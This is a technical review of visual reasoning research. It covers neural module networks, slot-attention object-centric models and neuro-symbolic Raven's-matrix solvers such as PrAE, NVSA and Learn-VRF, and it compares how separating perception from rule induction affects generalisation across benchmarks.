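NS-VQA's errors come from the network that translates questions into programs, and separating perception does not fix them. The older modules from Johnson and colleagues' system did badly even with correct programs. This is surprising because modules are meant to work in any combination.

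The new modules performed much better. Each passes on a short list of numbers instead of a large block, and further tests suggest that this is an important reason for the improvement. That supports using compact descriptions to pass information between the parts of a system. But each new module also takes the image as input again, so the separation is not strict.

The researchers then gave several systems 36 training examples of each new kind of question. When these examples included correct programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. Without the programs, it had to search for ones that led to the right answers, and it scored at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51% on the other, because the search almost never tried the right program. MAC scored 93% on that test but only 81% and 83% on the two comparison tests. NS-VQA's search is the closest these experiments come to rule induction,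 though the system is still given a question that describes the rule.

### How finely should a network divide its work?

In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, with 450 possible combinations. They trained networks on some of these combinations and tested them on others, always giving them the correct program. Some networks had one image encoder for all questions, some had one for each group of questions (such as those about colour), and some had one for each individual property, such as "red".

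Using one encoder per group worked best, outperforming other designs by about 15 points in some cases. Dividing the image encoder helped more than dividing the later modules. On CoGenT, the grouped design raised accuracy on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar combinations from 98.0% to 94.4%. These results are evidence for specialised perception, but not for a perception stage that works without information about the task, because the question determines which encoders process the image.

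Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, tested a more direct separation on gSCAN, where a system follows written instructions in a grid world. Their network had separate modules for perception and navigation and learned from extra generated examples. It improved exact-match accuracy by 70% and 40% on two tests where earlier systems had made no progress. The instructions again supply the rule. Ruis and Lake stress that generalisation remained very difficult even in this controlled setting.

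### Do modules do the jobs they are named for?

Johnson and colleagues examined which parts of the image affected their network's answers and concluded that its modules did what they were supposed to do. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked this more systematically on a different module network, using pairs of photographs and sentences that are true or false. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

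```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Researchers marked the objects that each module should select in 536 examples and compared these with the modules' actual selections. Perfect agreement would score 1, but the object detector limited the highest possible score to 0.89. The basic network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, almost as many as an end-to-end model (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11 for agreement.

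The counting module was a large part of the problem. It had access to the image features, so it could learn to find and count the black dogs itself, and training then did little to make the find and filter modules learn their own tasks. Removing this access raised the score to 0.28. In the best version, the find and filter modules were also trained on labelled objects beforehand, and each module received only its own part of the sentence. Otherwise, a module meant to find llamas could use the word "eating" from elsewhere in the sentence and find only the llamas that were eating. This version scored 0.47 and answered 68.7% of the questions correctly.

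These failures resemble reasoning shortcuts, and they weaken the argument that modules make errors easier to trace. If the "find dogs" module does the filtering that "filter black" is supposed to do, an engineer who relies on the modules' names will look for the fault in the wrong place.

In the image experiments, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. But in a separate experiment on text passages, training the modules to produce accurate intermediate outputs raised the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

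### What changes when a language model writes the program?

In 2023, two systems used general language models to write the programs. VisProg, by Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, prompts GPT-3 with example instructions and their programs, and GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction. ViperGPT, by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, gives a code-writing model descriptions of Python functions, such as one that finds objects, and runs the code the model writes. The programs use existing vision models, so neither system needs task-specific training.

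Having a language model write the programs in Python removes the need for thousands of labelled programs. Python is also more flexible than CLEVR's fixed set of functions. Johnson and colleagues suggested that a program could find an object with a unique shape by looping over the shapes and counting the objects of each, and a language model can write that loop.

But the rule still comes from the question. The language model also writes the program before any function has processed the image, so the program can respond to the image's contents only through conditions written in advance.

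The division of work between a program and the models it calls can also be misleading. One of ViperGPT's functions sends a VLM a question about all or part of an image. If the program sends the original question with the whole image, the VLM does all the work. Subramanian and colleagues had seen a similar effect with text, where a module that could answer questions directly raised the overall score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful. A fair comparison between such programs and an end-to-end VLM therefore has to measure how much of the reasoning the program leaves to the models it calls.

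## Do models that first divide a scene into objects reason better?

NS-VQA and NS-CL get their lists of objects from detectors trained on labelled examples. On ARC, a few lines of hand-written code can find the objects because every cell has an exact colour. An object-centric model learns to divide an image into objects, usually without labels, and represents each object as a separate vector called a slot. A slot keeps one object's colour and shape together, which is the binding that Greff and colleagues found missing in ordinary networks. If a good scene description makes reasoning easier, a network should reason better with slots than with ordinary image features.

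### How slot attention works

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary vision network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The method then creates a fixed number of slots with random starting values and improves them, usually over three rounds.

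Each round starts by scoring how well every location *i* matches every slot *j*. If Mᵢⱼ is this score, the share of location *i* that goes to slot *j* is

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ),

where the sum runs over all the slots. This formula is called a softmax, and it makes the shares of each location add up to 1. The slots therefore compete, because a location that gives more to one slot gives less to the others. In ordinary attention the sum runs over the locations, so two slots could both concentrate on the same object. Each slot then takes an average of the location features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value.

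Suppose there are two slots and three locations, two on a red cube and one on a blue ball. The cube's locations each score 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second, and the ball's location scores the reverse. The higher-scoring slot gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, of each location, and the other slot gets 12%. The first slot's average is then 94% cube and 6% ball, while the second slot's is 79% ball and 21% cube. In the next round the slots will usually match their own objects better, which makes the division sharper.

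During training, a decoder draws a separate picture from each slot, along with a mask that shows where the picture belongs. The combined pictures have to reproduce the original image, and the training uses no object labels. On simple CLEVR scenes, the resulting groups scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects. A network that produced its slots without competition scored 60.4.

Slot attention divides a scene into objects, but it doesn't necessarily separate perception from rule induction. Locatello and colleagues designed it so that it can also be trained jointly, end to end, with another task, in which case errors in the final answers change how the model divides the scene. Strict separation would require freezing the slots before the reasoner starts to learn. Even then, each slot is a list of numbers, and no particular entry has to represent "red".

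### Questions about colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 20,000 short computer-generated videos of colliding cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about them. Some questions ask for a description, such as an object's colour. Others ask what caused a collision, what will happen after the video ends, or what would have happened without one of the objects.

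The paper's own system, NS-DR, extends NS-VQA to video by adding a network that predicts how the objects move. Its training data included 4,000 frames with labelled objects and 1,000 questions with correct programs. MAC, the end-to-end model that did very well on CLEVR, could describe the videos but did badly on everything else, even when given labelled objects.

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) weakened what had looked like strong evidence for separation. It presented Aloe, which uses MONet, an earlier object-centric model, to turn each frame into object vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then takes the vectors from all the frames together with the words of the question. Aloe uses no programs or hand-written operations, and its only labels are the answers. During training, the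 transformer also has to reconstruct object vectors that are hidden from it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a multiple-choice question counts as correct only if the system judges every option correctly.

| System | Description | Explanation | Prediction | "What if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| MAC with labelled objects | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Aloe with ordinary image features | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
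| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

Object vectors clearly help Aloe, whose accuracy on the "what if" questions falls by 43 points without them. A symbolic reasoner is unnecessary, since Aloe doesn't have one and beats NS-DR, which does, by 33 points on the same questions. Yi and colleagues attribute NS-DR's low score to the network that predicts motion, which is less accurate over long periods, so the score doesn't show that symbolic reasoning failed.

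Aloe also has a separate perception stage, because Ding and colleagues trained MONet beforehand on single frames, without any questions. Results on CLEVRER favour a learned reasoner over a hand-written one, and both leading systems divide the scene into objects first. Neither has to find a rule, because the question specifies what to work out.

Ding and colleagues also used ACRE, which is closer to an abstraction task. Each problem shows six images of objects on a machine that lights up if at least one object is a "Blicket". Different objects are Blickets in different problems, so the system has to work out which ones are and then predict whether a new combination will light the machine. Sometimes the correct answer is that the outcome can't be determined. For example, if A and B light the machine together, and B also lights it alone, A may or may not be a Blicket. In a test where the number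 of lit machines differed from training, Aloe answered 94.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 16.1% for a neuro-symbolic system called NS-OPT. NS-OPT did better when the answer required combining evidence from several images, scoring 88.4% to Aloe's 71.2%. This is a limited kind of rule induction, since the machine always works the same way and only the list of Blickets changes.

Good object vectors (slots) don't guarantee good reasoning. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) kept the slots frozen and changed only how a network learned to predict the objects' movements. In one version, the network had to reconstruct the paths of hidden objects from those of the others. The network then passed its predictions to a question-answering network with Aloe's design. Hiding four of the seven slots in training raised accuracy on CLEVRER's "what if" questions from 47.7% to 68.8%.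 With slots from a different encoder, hiding two worked best, and hiding four gave worse results than hiding none.

They found something similar in a task where a robot has to push an object into position. Planning with ordinary image features succeeded 91.3% of the time. Replacing these features with slots cut the success rate to 60.7% when nothing else changed. A different type of predictor raised it to 76.0%, and hiding objects during training raised it to 88.7%. The main benefit of slots here was efficiency, since the final system used about 1% as many input numbers and planned more than eight times as fast.

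### Can a rule learned on five objects work on 95 others?

CLEVRER's test videos contain the same kinds of objects as its training videos, but a rule like "the first and third are the same" should also work for objects the solver has never encountered. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, tested this kind of generalization with the Abstract Reasoning Tasks (ART), which use 100 written characters as objects. In the hardest version, a network trains on problems with only five characters and is tested on problems with the other 95.

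ART has four tasks. In same/different, the network classifies two objects as the same or different. In match-to-sample, it picks the pair with the same relation as a sample pair. In distribution-of-three, it is given a row of three objects and picks the one missing from a second row. In identity rules, the first row follows a pattern such as ABA or ABB, and the network picks the object that completes the same pattern in the second row.

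The same research group has built three models that reason from slots. The first, STSN, gives the slots to a transformer, which scores each candidate answer. The second, OCRA, splits each slot into a vector *z* for the object's appearance and another for its position. It then compares every pair of objects *k* and *l* by computing a single number,

(zₖW) · (zₗW),

where W is a learned matrix that can emphasise the features that matter for the task. OCRA's transformer receives these numbers and the objects' positions, but never their appearance. The researchers call this restriction a relational bottleneck. A transformer that has learned "the first and third objects are alike" from five characters can apply this to new ones, as long as the comparison still works for them.

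The third model, from *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024), keeps the bottleneck but compares objects through a form of attention, which makes it practical for scenes with many objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on five characters. GAMR is a network that moves its attention around the image step by step.

| Model | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
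|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an ordinary image network | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| GAMR with slots | 63.0 | 59.6 | 32.8 | 61.9 |
| Frozen slots and a transformer, as in STSN | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

Object slots alone are not enough to improve reasoning. GAMR did worse with slots than without them on all four tasks, and MAC similarly did worse on CLEVR when it received object features. The two best models combine slots with a relational bottleneck.

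Mondal and colleagues removed one part of the model at a time to measure how much each contributes. When they replaced the slots with a plain four-by-four grid of image regions, accuracy fell to chance on match-to-sample but by only 6 to 10 points on the other tasks. Removing the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 16 to 51 points, and it hurt more than removing the slots on every task except match-to-sample. Much of the success therefore comes from restricting what the reasoner can use, and dividing the scene into objects makes this restriction possible.

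Another of these experiments tests separation more directly. Webb and colleagues first trained OCRA's slots to reconstruct 180,000 images of other characters and then froze them. When they instead trained the slots only on the reasoning task, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 58.7% on match-to-sample and from 92.8% to 53.5% on identity rules. But the slots trained this way had processed only five characters, so the drop may be due more to the lack of varied images than to the lack of separate perceptual training.

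A better comparison would give both models the same varied images and let only one keep adjusting its slots. Mondal and colleagues did roughly this with PGM, a set of 1.2 million Raven-style matrix puzzles. STSN and the Slot Abstractor started with the same trained slots. STSN kept adjusting them as it learned the puzzles, while the Slot Abstractor left them frozen.

| PGM test | STSN | Slot Abstractor |
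|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like those in training | 98.2 | 91.5 |
| Values between those in training | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Values outside the training range | 20.4 | 39.3 |
| Puzzles like those in training, with 20% of the data | 53.4 | 71.3 |

Joint training works better when the data are plentiful and the test resembles the training set, and frozen slots work better otherwise. But STSN also lacks the bottleneck, so the frozen slots may not explain the difference. After training on puzzles with no rules about the colour of shapes, the Slot Abstractor scored 14.3% on puzzles with such rules, where guessing gives 12.5%. OCRA could not run on PGM because a puzzle can need 144 slots, which make about 20,000 pairs.

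Slots also help less with rules about position. On SVRT's spatial tasks, with 500 training examples per task, GAMR, which doesn't use slots, scored 97.4%, and the Slot Abstractor scored 91.7%.

None of these models outputs an explicit rule. They also train separately on each ART task, so they learn in advance what kind of comparison to make, such as comparing the two rows, and only the pattern changes from problem to problem. An ARC solver would have to infer from a few demonstrations that it should compare rows.

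*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) made the step from perception to reasoning more symbolic. Its model turns each number in a frozen slot into a series of bits that record which thresholds the number exceeds. Small look-up tables then compare the corresponding bits of two objects, further tables combine the results, and the model scores each answer by counting ones. With five training characters, it scored 98.6%, 88.5%, 84.4% and 91.5% on the four ART tasks. This is close to OCRA overall, with half to three quarters as many parameters. The Slot Abstractor is still better on the last three tasks. These results show that a reasoner can do well on these simple images using only bits whose meanings were not specified.

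### Two studies from 2026 that disagree

Large pretrained vision networks such as DINOv2 divide an image into a grid of small patches and produce a vector for each one, called a dense feature. Many recent object-centric models compress these features into a few slots, which raises the question of whether the compression helps or hurts reasoning.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared DINOv2's 256 patch vectors with seven slots from DINOSAURv2, a model built on top of it. They used three kinds of computer-generated scene. In one of them, CLEVRTex, the possible shapes, sizes and materials make 192 different objects. Training images contained 80%, 40% or 20% of these objects, and test images contained only the 20% that they had kept back. A small transformer learned to answer questions about the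 images. These are its accuracies on the new objects, in per cent:

| Answering network | Features | 80% of objects in training | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Dense | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | Dense | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better than dense features when the new combinations are harder or when data, variety or computing power is limited. The evidence on limited resources is good. On one dataset, dense features needed 1.5 times the compute to match the slots' best score and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. On another, dense features overtook the slots only with the larger network and all 40,000 training images. The claim about harder combinations depends mainly on results from the smaller network. With the larger one,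 the slots' lead in the hardest condition was at most 0.4 points on any of the three datasets.

When the researchers used a learned attention layer to reduce the dense features to seven vectors, the smaller network did 8 to 17 points worse on CLEVRTex than it did with slots. Having fewer vectors therefore doesn't explain the advantage of slots on its own.

In another condition, perception was perfect because the answering network received the true properties of every object. The network was then almost always right about familiar objects. On new CLEVRTex objects, it scored nearly 100% after training on 80% of the objects, but struggled to reach a score of 80% after training on 20% of them. Even a perfect scene description doesn't ensure that a learned reasoner will handle new combinations of properties.

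In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with vision-language models. They connected either dense features or slots to pretrained language models and trained each combination to answer questions about photographs. The table gives results with the language model Phi-4. POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is present, CV-Bench includes questions about spatial relations, GQA has questions that take several steps to answer, and RefCOCO requires the model to locate the object a phrase describes.

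| Features | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, DINOv2 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| Slots, FT-DINO | 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| Slots, DINOSAURv2 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| Dense, the older DINOv1 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 46.2 |

Both slot models are built on DINOv2, yet on RefCOCO they do worse than the dense features of DINOv2's predecessor. Seven slots may be too few for a photograph, so Dev and colleagues also tried FT-DINO with 64 and 144. With 144 slots and a different language model, it scored 83.2% on POPE and 56.9% on CV-Bench, still below the 86.8% and 59.2% for dense features. They don't report RefCOCO scores for 64 or 144 slots, so it is unclear how much of the gap there, the largest of the three, would remain.

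### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies tested the same slot method, DINOSAURv2, so the method can't explain their disagreement. The training images probably matter more. Kapl and colleagues trained their slots on the same type of scene they used in the test, with at most six objects, so seven slots were enough for every object and the background. Dev and colleagues trained theirs on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on several other benchmarks. Photographs can contain many more objects, and they often have no single correct division. For example, a shirt might be an object or part of a person.

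The tasks also require different information. A short list of objects works well for questions about colours, materials and numbers of objects, but RefCOCO requires precise locations, which are easily lost when 256 vectors are reduced to seven.

The studies also measure different things. Kapl and colleagues control exactly which combinations appear in training and score only the new ones, while Dev and colleagues measure general accuracy without controlling which combinations their models have seen. Dev and colleagues also use language models that are far larger than a five-layer transformer and have learned a great deal from text.

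Given these differences, the results are fairly consistent. In the first study, slots lose their advantage as the training data become larger and more varied and the answering network grows. The second study uses much larger and more varied training data and a much larger answering network, so one would expect dense features to outperform slots there. Neither study includes a test of new combinations in photographs with a large language model, which would show whether slots keep any advantage. The studies also don't require a model to find a rule, because every question specifies what to look for.

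### What gets lost in a slot?

Slots could do badly because they divide the scene in the wrong places or because they describe the resulting pieces poorly. To tell these apart, Dev and colleagues kept the regions that a slot model had found but replaced each slot with the plain average of the DINOv2 patch vectors in its region. Because the division is the same, any change in the results must come from the description.

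| Model | Vector for each region | MME score | POPE (%) | CV-Bench (%) | Object category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINO, 7 slots | Slot | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| FT-DINO, 7 slots | Patch average | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| FT-DINO, 144 slots | Slot | 1,453 | 83.2 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| FT-DINO, 144 slots | Patch average | 1,600 | 84.1 | 58.7 | 77.7 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | Slot | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
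| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | Patch average | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 | 62.8 |

MME is a general test of VLMs, and the last column shows how often a simple classifier could name the object from its vector. For FT-DINO, the plain average is better on every measure, so its slots lose information that the patches contained. But DINOSAURv2's slots are about as good as the averages. Dev and colleagues' table therefore suggests that the loss depends on the model, although they describe it as intrinsic to slot encoding.

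FT-DINO finds better regions than DINOSAURv2, and in the same table it scores higher on all three VLM tests when both use patch averages. A better division into objects therefore leads to better answers when the objects are described equally well. The averages still score lower than the full set of patch vectors, so reducing each region to a single vector loses some useful information.

Selecting objects can help even a model that works from dense features. Dev and colleagues used an object detector to find the objects a question mentions and blacked out the rest of the photograph. This raised one VLM's POPE score from 80.5% to 81.7% and another's from 78.7% to 81.9%. In this method, however, the question determines what the model perceives, much as critics of separation recommend.

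### New combinations of shape and rotation

A slot can also describe an object well enough to redraw it and still be a poor basis for reasoning. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) trained slot attention on images of simple shapes but left out some combinations of properties. The model handled new pairs of shape and colour well, but when half the rotations of a heart were left out, its reconstruction error rose from 1.5 to 3.1. It seemed to identify the shape and the angle but drew the heart badly. The failure was mild compared with that of an ordinary network without slots, which had an error of 14.2.

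Montero and colleagues suspected that turning a heart creates small details the model had never learned to draw, such as its dip at a new angle. To test this, they used pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, which have only straight edges and right angles. They trained a simplified model with a single slot on the twelve shapes, leaving out half the rotations of four of them. The model redrew these four shapes well at the missing angles, and it could also redraw shapes that were absent from training.

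But when a classifier tried to name the shape from the slot, its accuracy fell from 97.7% on familiar combinations to 49.9% on new ones. These results come from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. It matters for separating perception from rule induction because most slot models learn by reconstructing images. A reasoner that has learned to recognise a cross in a slot at some angles may fail to recognise it at others, even though the slot contains everything needed to draw it.

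## Which kind of system does better on Raven's matrices?

When a slot model gives a wrong answer, it is often hard to tell whether it misread the objects or picked the wrong rule. Computer-generated versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices make this easier. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), which introduced the PGM dataset, describes a program that first picks the rules, such as a progression in the colour of the shapes, and then draws panels that obey them. Because the program sets the attributes of every panel, researchers can give a reasoner the true attributes instead of the images. This removes perception errors, so any remaining errors must come from the reasoning.

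Most of this work uses RAVEN, a dataset of 70,000 matrices in seven layouts. As Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, the objects have five shapes, six sizes and ten shades, and each panel holds one to nine objects. Each attribute follows one of four kinds of rule along the rows. It can stay constant, or it can rise or fall by one or two at each step (progression). Its third value can be the sum or difference of the first two (arithmetic), or each row can contain the same three values in a different order (distribute three). Each matrix has eight candidate answers, so random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

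Suppose the panels contain these numbers of objects:

```
1  2  3
2  3  4
3  4  ?
```

The first row could be a progression, arithmetic (1 + 2 = 3) or the start of a distribute-three pattern. The second row rules out the last two, since 2 + 3 is not 4 and the row has no 1, so the missing panel needs five objects. Shape, size and colour follow their own rules, which the solver has to work out in the same way.

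### Finding a rule when the counts are uncertain

This is easy for a program that knows the counts, but a perception network supplies only probabilities. *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced PrAE, which carries these probabilities through the whole calculation. A small network estimates whether each region of a panel contains an object and, if so, its shape, size and colour. PrAE combines these estimates into probabilities for the whole panel, such as 90% for one object and 10% for two. It processes each panel separately, as strict separation requires.

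PrAE then scores each rule by adding up the probabilities of every reading of the eight panels that fits the rule. Suppose the perception step assigns a probability of 90% to the right count in each panel of the matrix above and 10% to a count one too high.

| Rule | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression by one | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.820 | 0.437 |
| Arithmetic, sum | 0.747 | 0.081 | 1.000 | 0.061 |

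In the first row, two readings fit a progression: 1, 2, 3 (0.9³ = 0.729) and 2, 3, 4 (0.1³ = 0.001). Arithmetic scores slightly higher because three readings fit it (1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 4; and 2, 2, 4). In the second row, though, only the unlikely reading 2, 3, 5 fits arithmetic, so the progression gets 88% of the probability overall. PrAE applies the progression to the last row, predicts five objects with 90% probability and six with 10%, and chooses the candidate closest to its predictions for all the attributes.

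Zhang, Jia and colleagues wrote PrAE's rules by hand. The system infers which rule governs each attribute, but it can't find a rule outside this list. Its perception is trained jointly with the reasoning and needs no labels for shapes or colours. The system does need labels for the correct rules, because training on the answers alone had trouble getting started.

### How long vectors replace the search

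Adding up every possible reading takes a lot of computation. Each of the nine places in a 3×3 grid can be full or empty, so a panel with at least one object has 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible arrangements. A distribute-three rule on position uses three of these arrangements, and there are 12 ways to place them so that each appears once in every row and column. That makes about 265 million possibilities. PrAE searches only some of them, and when Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues removed this restriction, solving 2,000 matrices took 10.7 days instead of 10.8 hours.

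Their own system, the neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA), replaces the search with operations on long vectors. The vector for the number one has 1,024 entries in four blocks of 256, with a single 1 at a random position in each block. Suppose these positions are 17, 203, 88 and 5. An operation called binding adds the positions in each block, starting again from 0 after 255. Binding the vector with itself gives 34, 150, 176 and 10, which stands for two. Binding the vectors for one and two gives 51, 97, 8 and 15, which stands for three, so NVSA can add two numbers with a single vector operation.

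This is most useful when the numbers are uncertain, because a weighted sum of vectors can represent several possible counts at once. Write V₁ for the vector that stands for one, and so on. Binding the first two panels of the top row then gives

(0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₂) ⊛ (0.9 V₂ + 0.1 V₃) = 0.81 V₃ + 0.18 V₄ + 0.01 V₅.

The third panel is 0.9 V₃ + 0.1 V₄. Comparing the two gives 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.747, the same score PrAE reached by listing the readings. In practice, vectors for different numbers can overlap by chance, which adds a little noise.

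For the distribute three rule, NVSA binds all three panels in each row. Order doesn't affect the result, so two rows with the same three arrangements produce the same vector. A few vector comparisons replace the 265 million checks, and NVSA then looks up the missing arrangement among 511 stored vectors. Given the true attributes, it solved the 2,000 matrices in 63 minutes, 244 times faster than the full search, with almost the same accuracy (96.9% against 97.5%). On the 2×2 grid, which has only 15 arrangements, it was slower than the search, taking 12.6 minutes instead of 1.1.

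### Can a system learn the rules?

NVSA's rules are hand-written too. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid hand-written rules with ALANS, a system they describe in *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*. ALANS represents each value as a matrix of numbers and, for each new problem, calculates the operation that best connects the panels in the first two rows.

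In a simplified version with single numbers, 2ᵏ stands for a count of *k*, so the first row of the example becomes 2, 4, 8 and the second becomes 4, 8, 16. Each panel is twice the one before, so the operation is "multiply by 2". Applying it to 2⁴ gives 2⁵, or five objects. A progression by two would produce "multiply by 4" without anyone having defined it. ALANS still has built-in knowledge, since its designers chose the general forms an operation can take, and its training uses labels that identify the correct form.

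*Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) presents Learn-VRF, which learns its rules during training and then chooses among them for each problem. Each rule is a formula that adds at most three panel values and subtracts at most three others, and training determines which panels it uses. The formula it learned for progressions is equivalent to adding the change across the first row to the first panel of the third row. In the example, this gives 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. But such formulas can't express some position rules, like "fill every place that is full in either of the first two panels". This limits Learn-VRF to about 76% on the 2×2 grid.

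*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes an older solver that worked out the rule for each problem from that problem's own panels. It calculated the change from each panel to the next and averaged these changes into a single rule vector. According to Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, solvers of this kind handled only progressions and did no perception of their own.

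### The flaw in RAVEN's answers

RAVEN's wrong answers are copies of the right answer with one attribute changed. If the right answer is five small grey squares, the wrong ones might include six small grey squares, five large grey squares, five small black squares and five small grey circles. "Five", "small", "grey" and "square" are each the most common value among the candidates, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the matrix. CoPINet, an end-to-end network, scored higher when researchers trained and tested it on the answers alone than when they included the matrix.

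I-RAVEN keeps the same matrices but balances the answers. For example, if three attributes each take two values, the eight possible combinations contain every value four times, and no value is the most common. These are average accuracies on both versions, in per cent:

| System | Explicit rules | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | None | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| DCNet | None | 93.6 | 49.4 |
| MRNet | None | 74.7 | 75.0 |
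| SCL | None | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| PrAE | Hand-written | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| ALANS | Calculated for each problem | 74.4 | 78.5 |
| NVSA | Hand-written | 87.7 | 88.1 |

The last three systems can't exploit the flaw, because they predict the missing panel before comparing it with the candidates. PrAE even does better on I-RAVEN, probably because one misread attribute is enough to make it choose a wrong answer in RAVEN.

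CoPINet and DCNet lose about 45 points, but SCL loses only three and finishes within four points of NVSA, so the large drops are not due to end-to-end learning in general. On PGM, which adds logical rules such as "exclusive or", NVSA scored 68.3%, well below the 93.4% originally reported for MRNet. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues could reproduce only 68.3% for MRNet, but the slot model STSN reached 98.2% in tests by Mondal and colleagues. Ordinary accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer a neuro-symbolic system.

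### Rules and attributes missing from training

The differences are much larger when the test contains rules that were missing from training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues made three such tests with the 3×3 grid. In the first, systems were trained on some versions of each kind of rule and tested on the others. In the second, they were trained on constant and progression rules and tested on arithmetic, and in the third, the reverse. With I-RAVEN's balanced answers, ALANS averaged 65.4%, CoPINet 26.4% and SCL 25.7%. On ordinary problems in the same layout, ALANS led SCL by only three points, 72.9% to 69.9%. This is good evidence that the ability to calculate new operations helps a reasoner handle unfamiliar rules.

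Other tests leave a rule out of training for one attribute only. For example, training might include progressions in size but never in colour. NVSA scored between 78% and 100% on such tests, and CoPINet between 25% and 39%. But NVSA's designers had already programmed it to look for progressions in colour, so the test required only its perception to generalise.

Learn-VRF is more informative because it had to learn its rules. It and an ordinary network were both given the true attributes of matrices with one object per panel, so separating perception from rule induction doesn't explain the difference in their scores. Learn-VRF scored at least 98.8% on all 11 tests, while the ordinary network scored between 15% and 75%. Learn-VRF uses the same formulas for every attribute, whereas the ordinary network had a separate part for each one and couldn't transfer what it learned about size to colour.

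NVSA has trouble perceiving new combinations of attributes. In one test, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues trained it on every shape in some positions and some shapes in every position, then tested it on the remaining combinations. They did the same for all six pairs of attributes, and accuracy was zero each time. Each combination has its own unrelated vector, so learning to recognise one doesn't help the network recognise another. A revised encoding that keeps the attributes separate raised accuracy to between 15% and 72% for four of the pairs, but accuracy stayed at zero for shape with position and shape with size.

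### What changes when perception is perfect?

Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues tested NVSA's reasoner with three kinds of perception. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the three layouts with the most varied positions. The layout in the last column places a 2×2 grid inside a larger shape. The first two rows are from I-RAVEN and the third is from RAVEN, which has the same matrices.

| Perception | 2×2 grid | 3×3 grid | Grid inside a shape |
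|---|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly, without attribute labels | 96.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Trained separately, with attribute labels | 99.5 | 97.1 | 96.4 |
| Perfect | 99.2 | 96.9 | 99.6 |

Almost all the errors under joint training therefore come from perception. Across all seven layouts, separate training raised accuracy from 88.1% to 99.0%. This is one of the clearest successes for strict separation, but it relied on hand-written rules and on labels for every object in 42,000 matrices. The labels alone could explain the improvement, since joint training was not tested with the same labels. Fewer labels might be enough, because with 6,000 labelled matrices the perception network still read 97.2% of panels without any mistake, compared with 99.8% for the full set.

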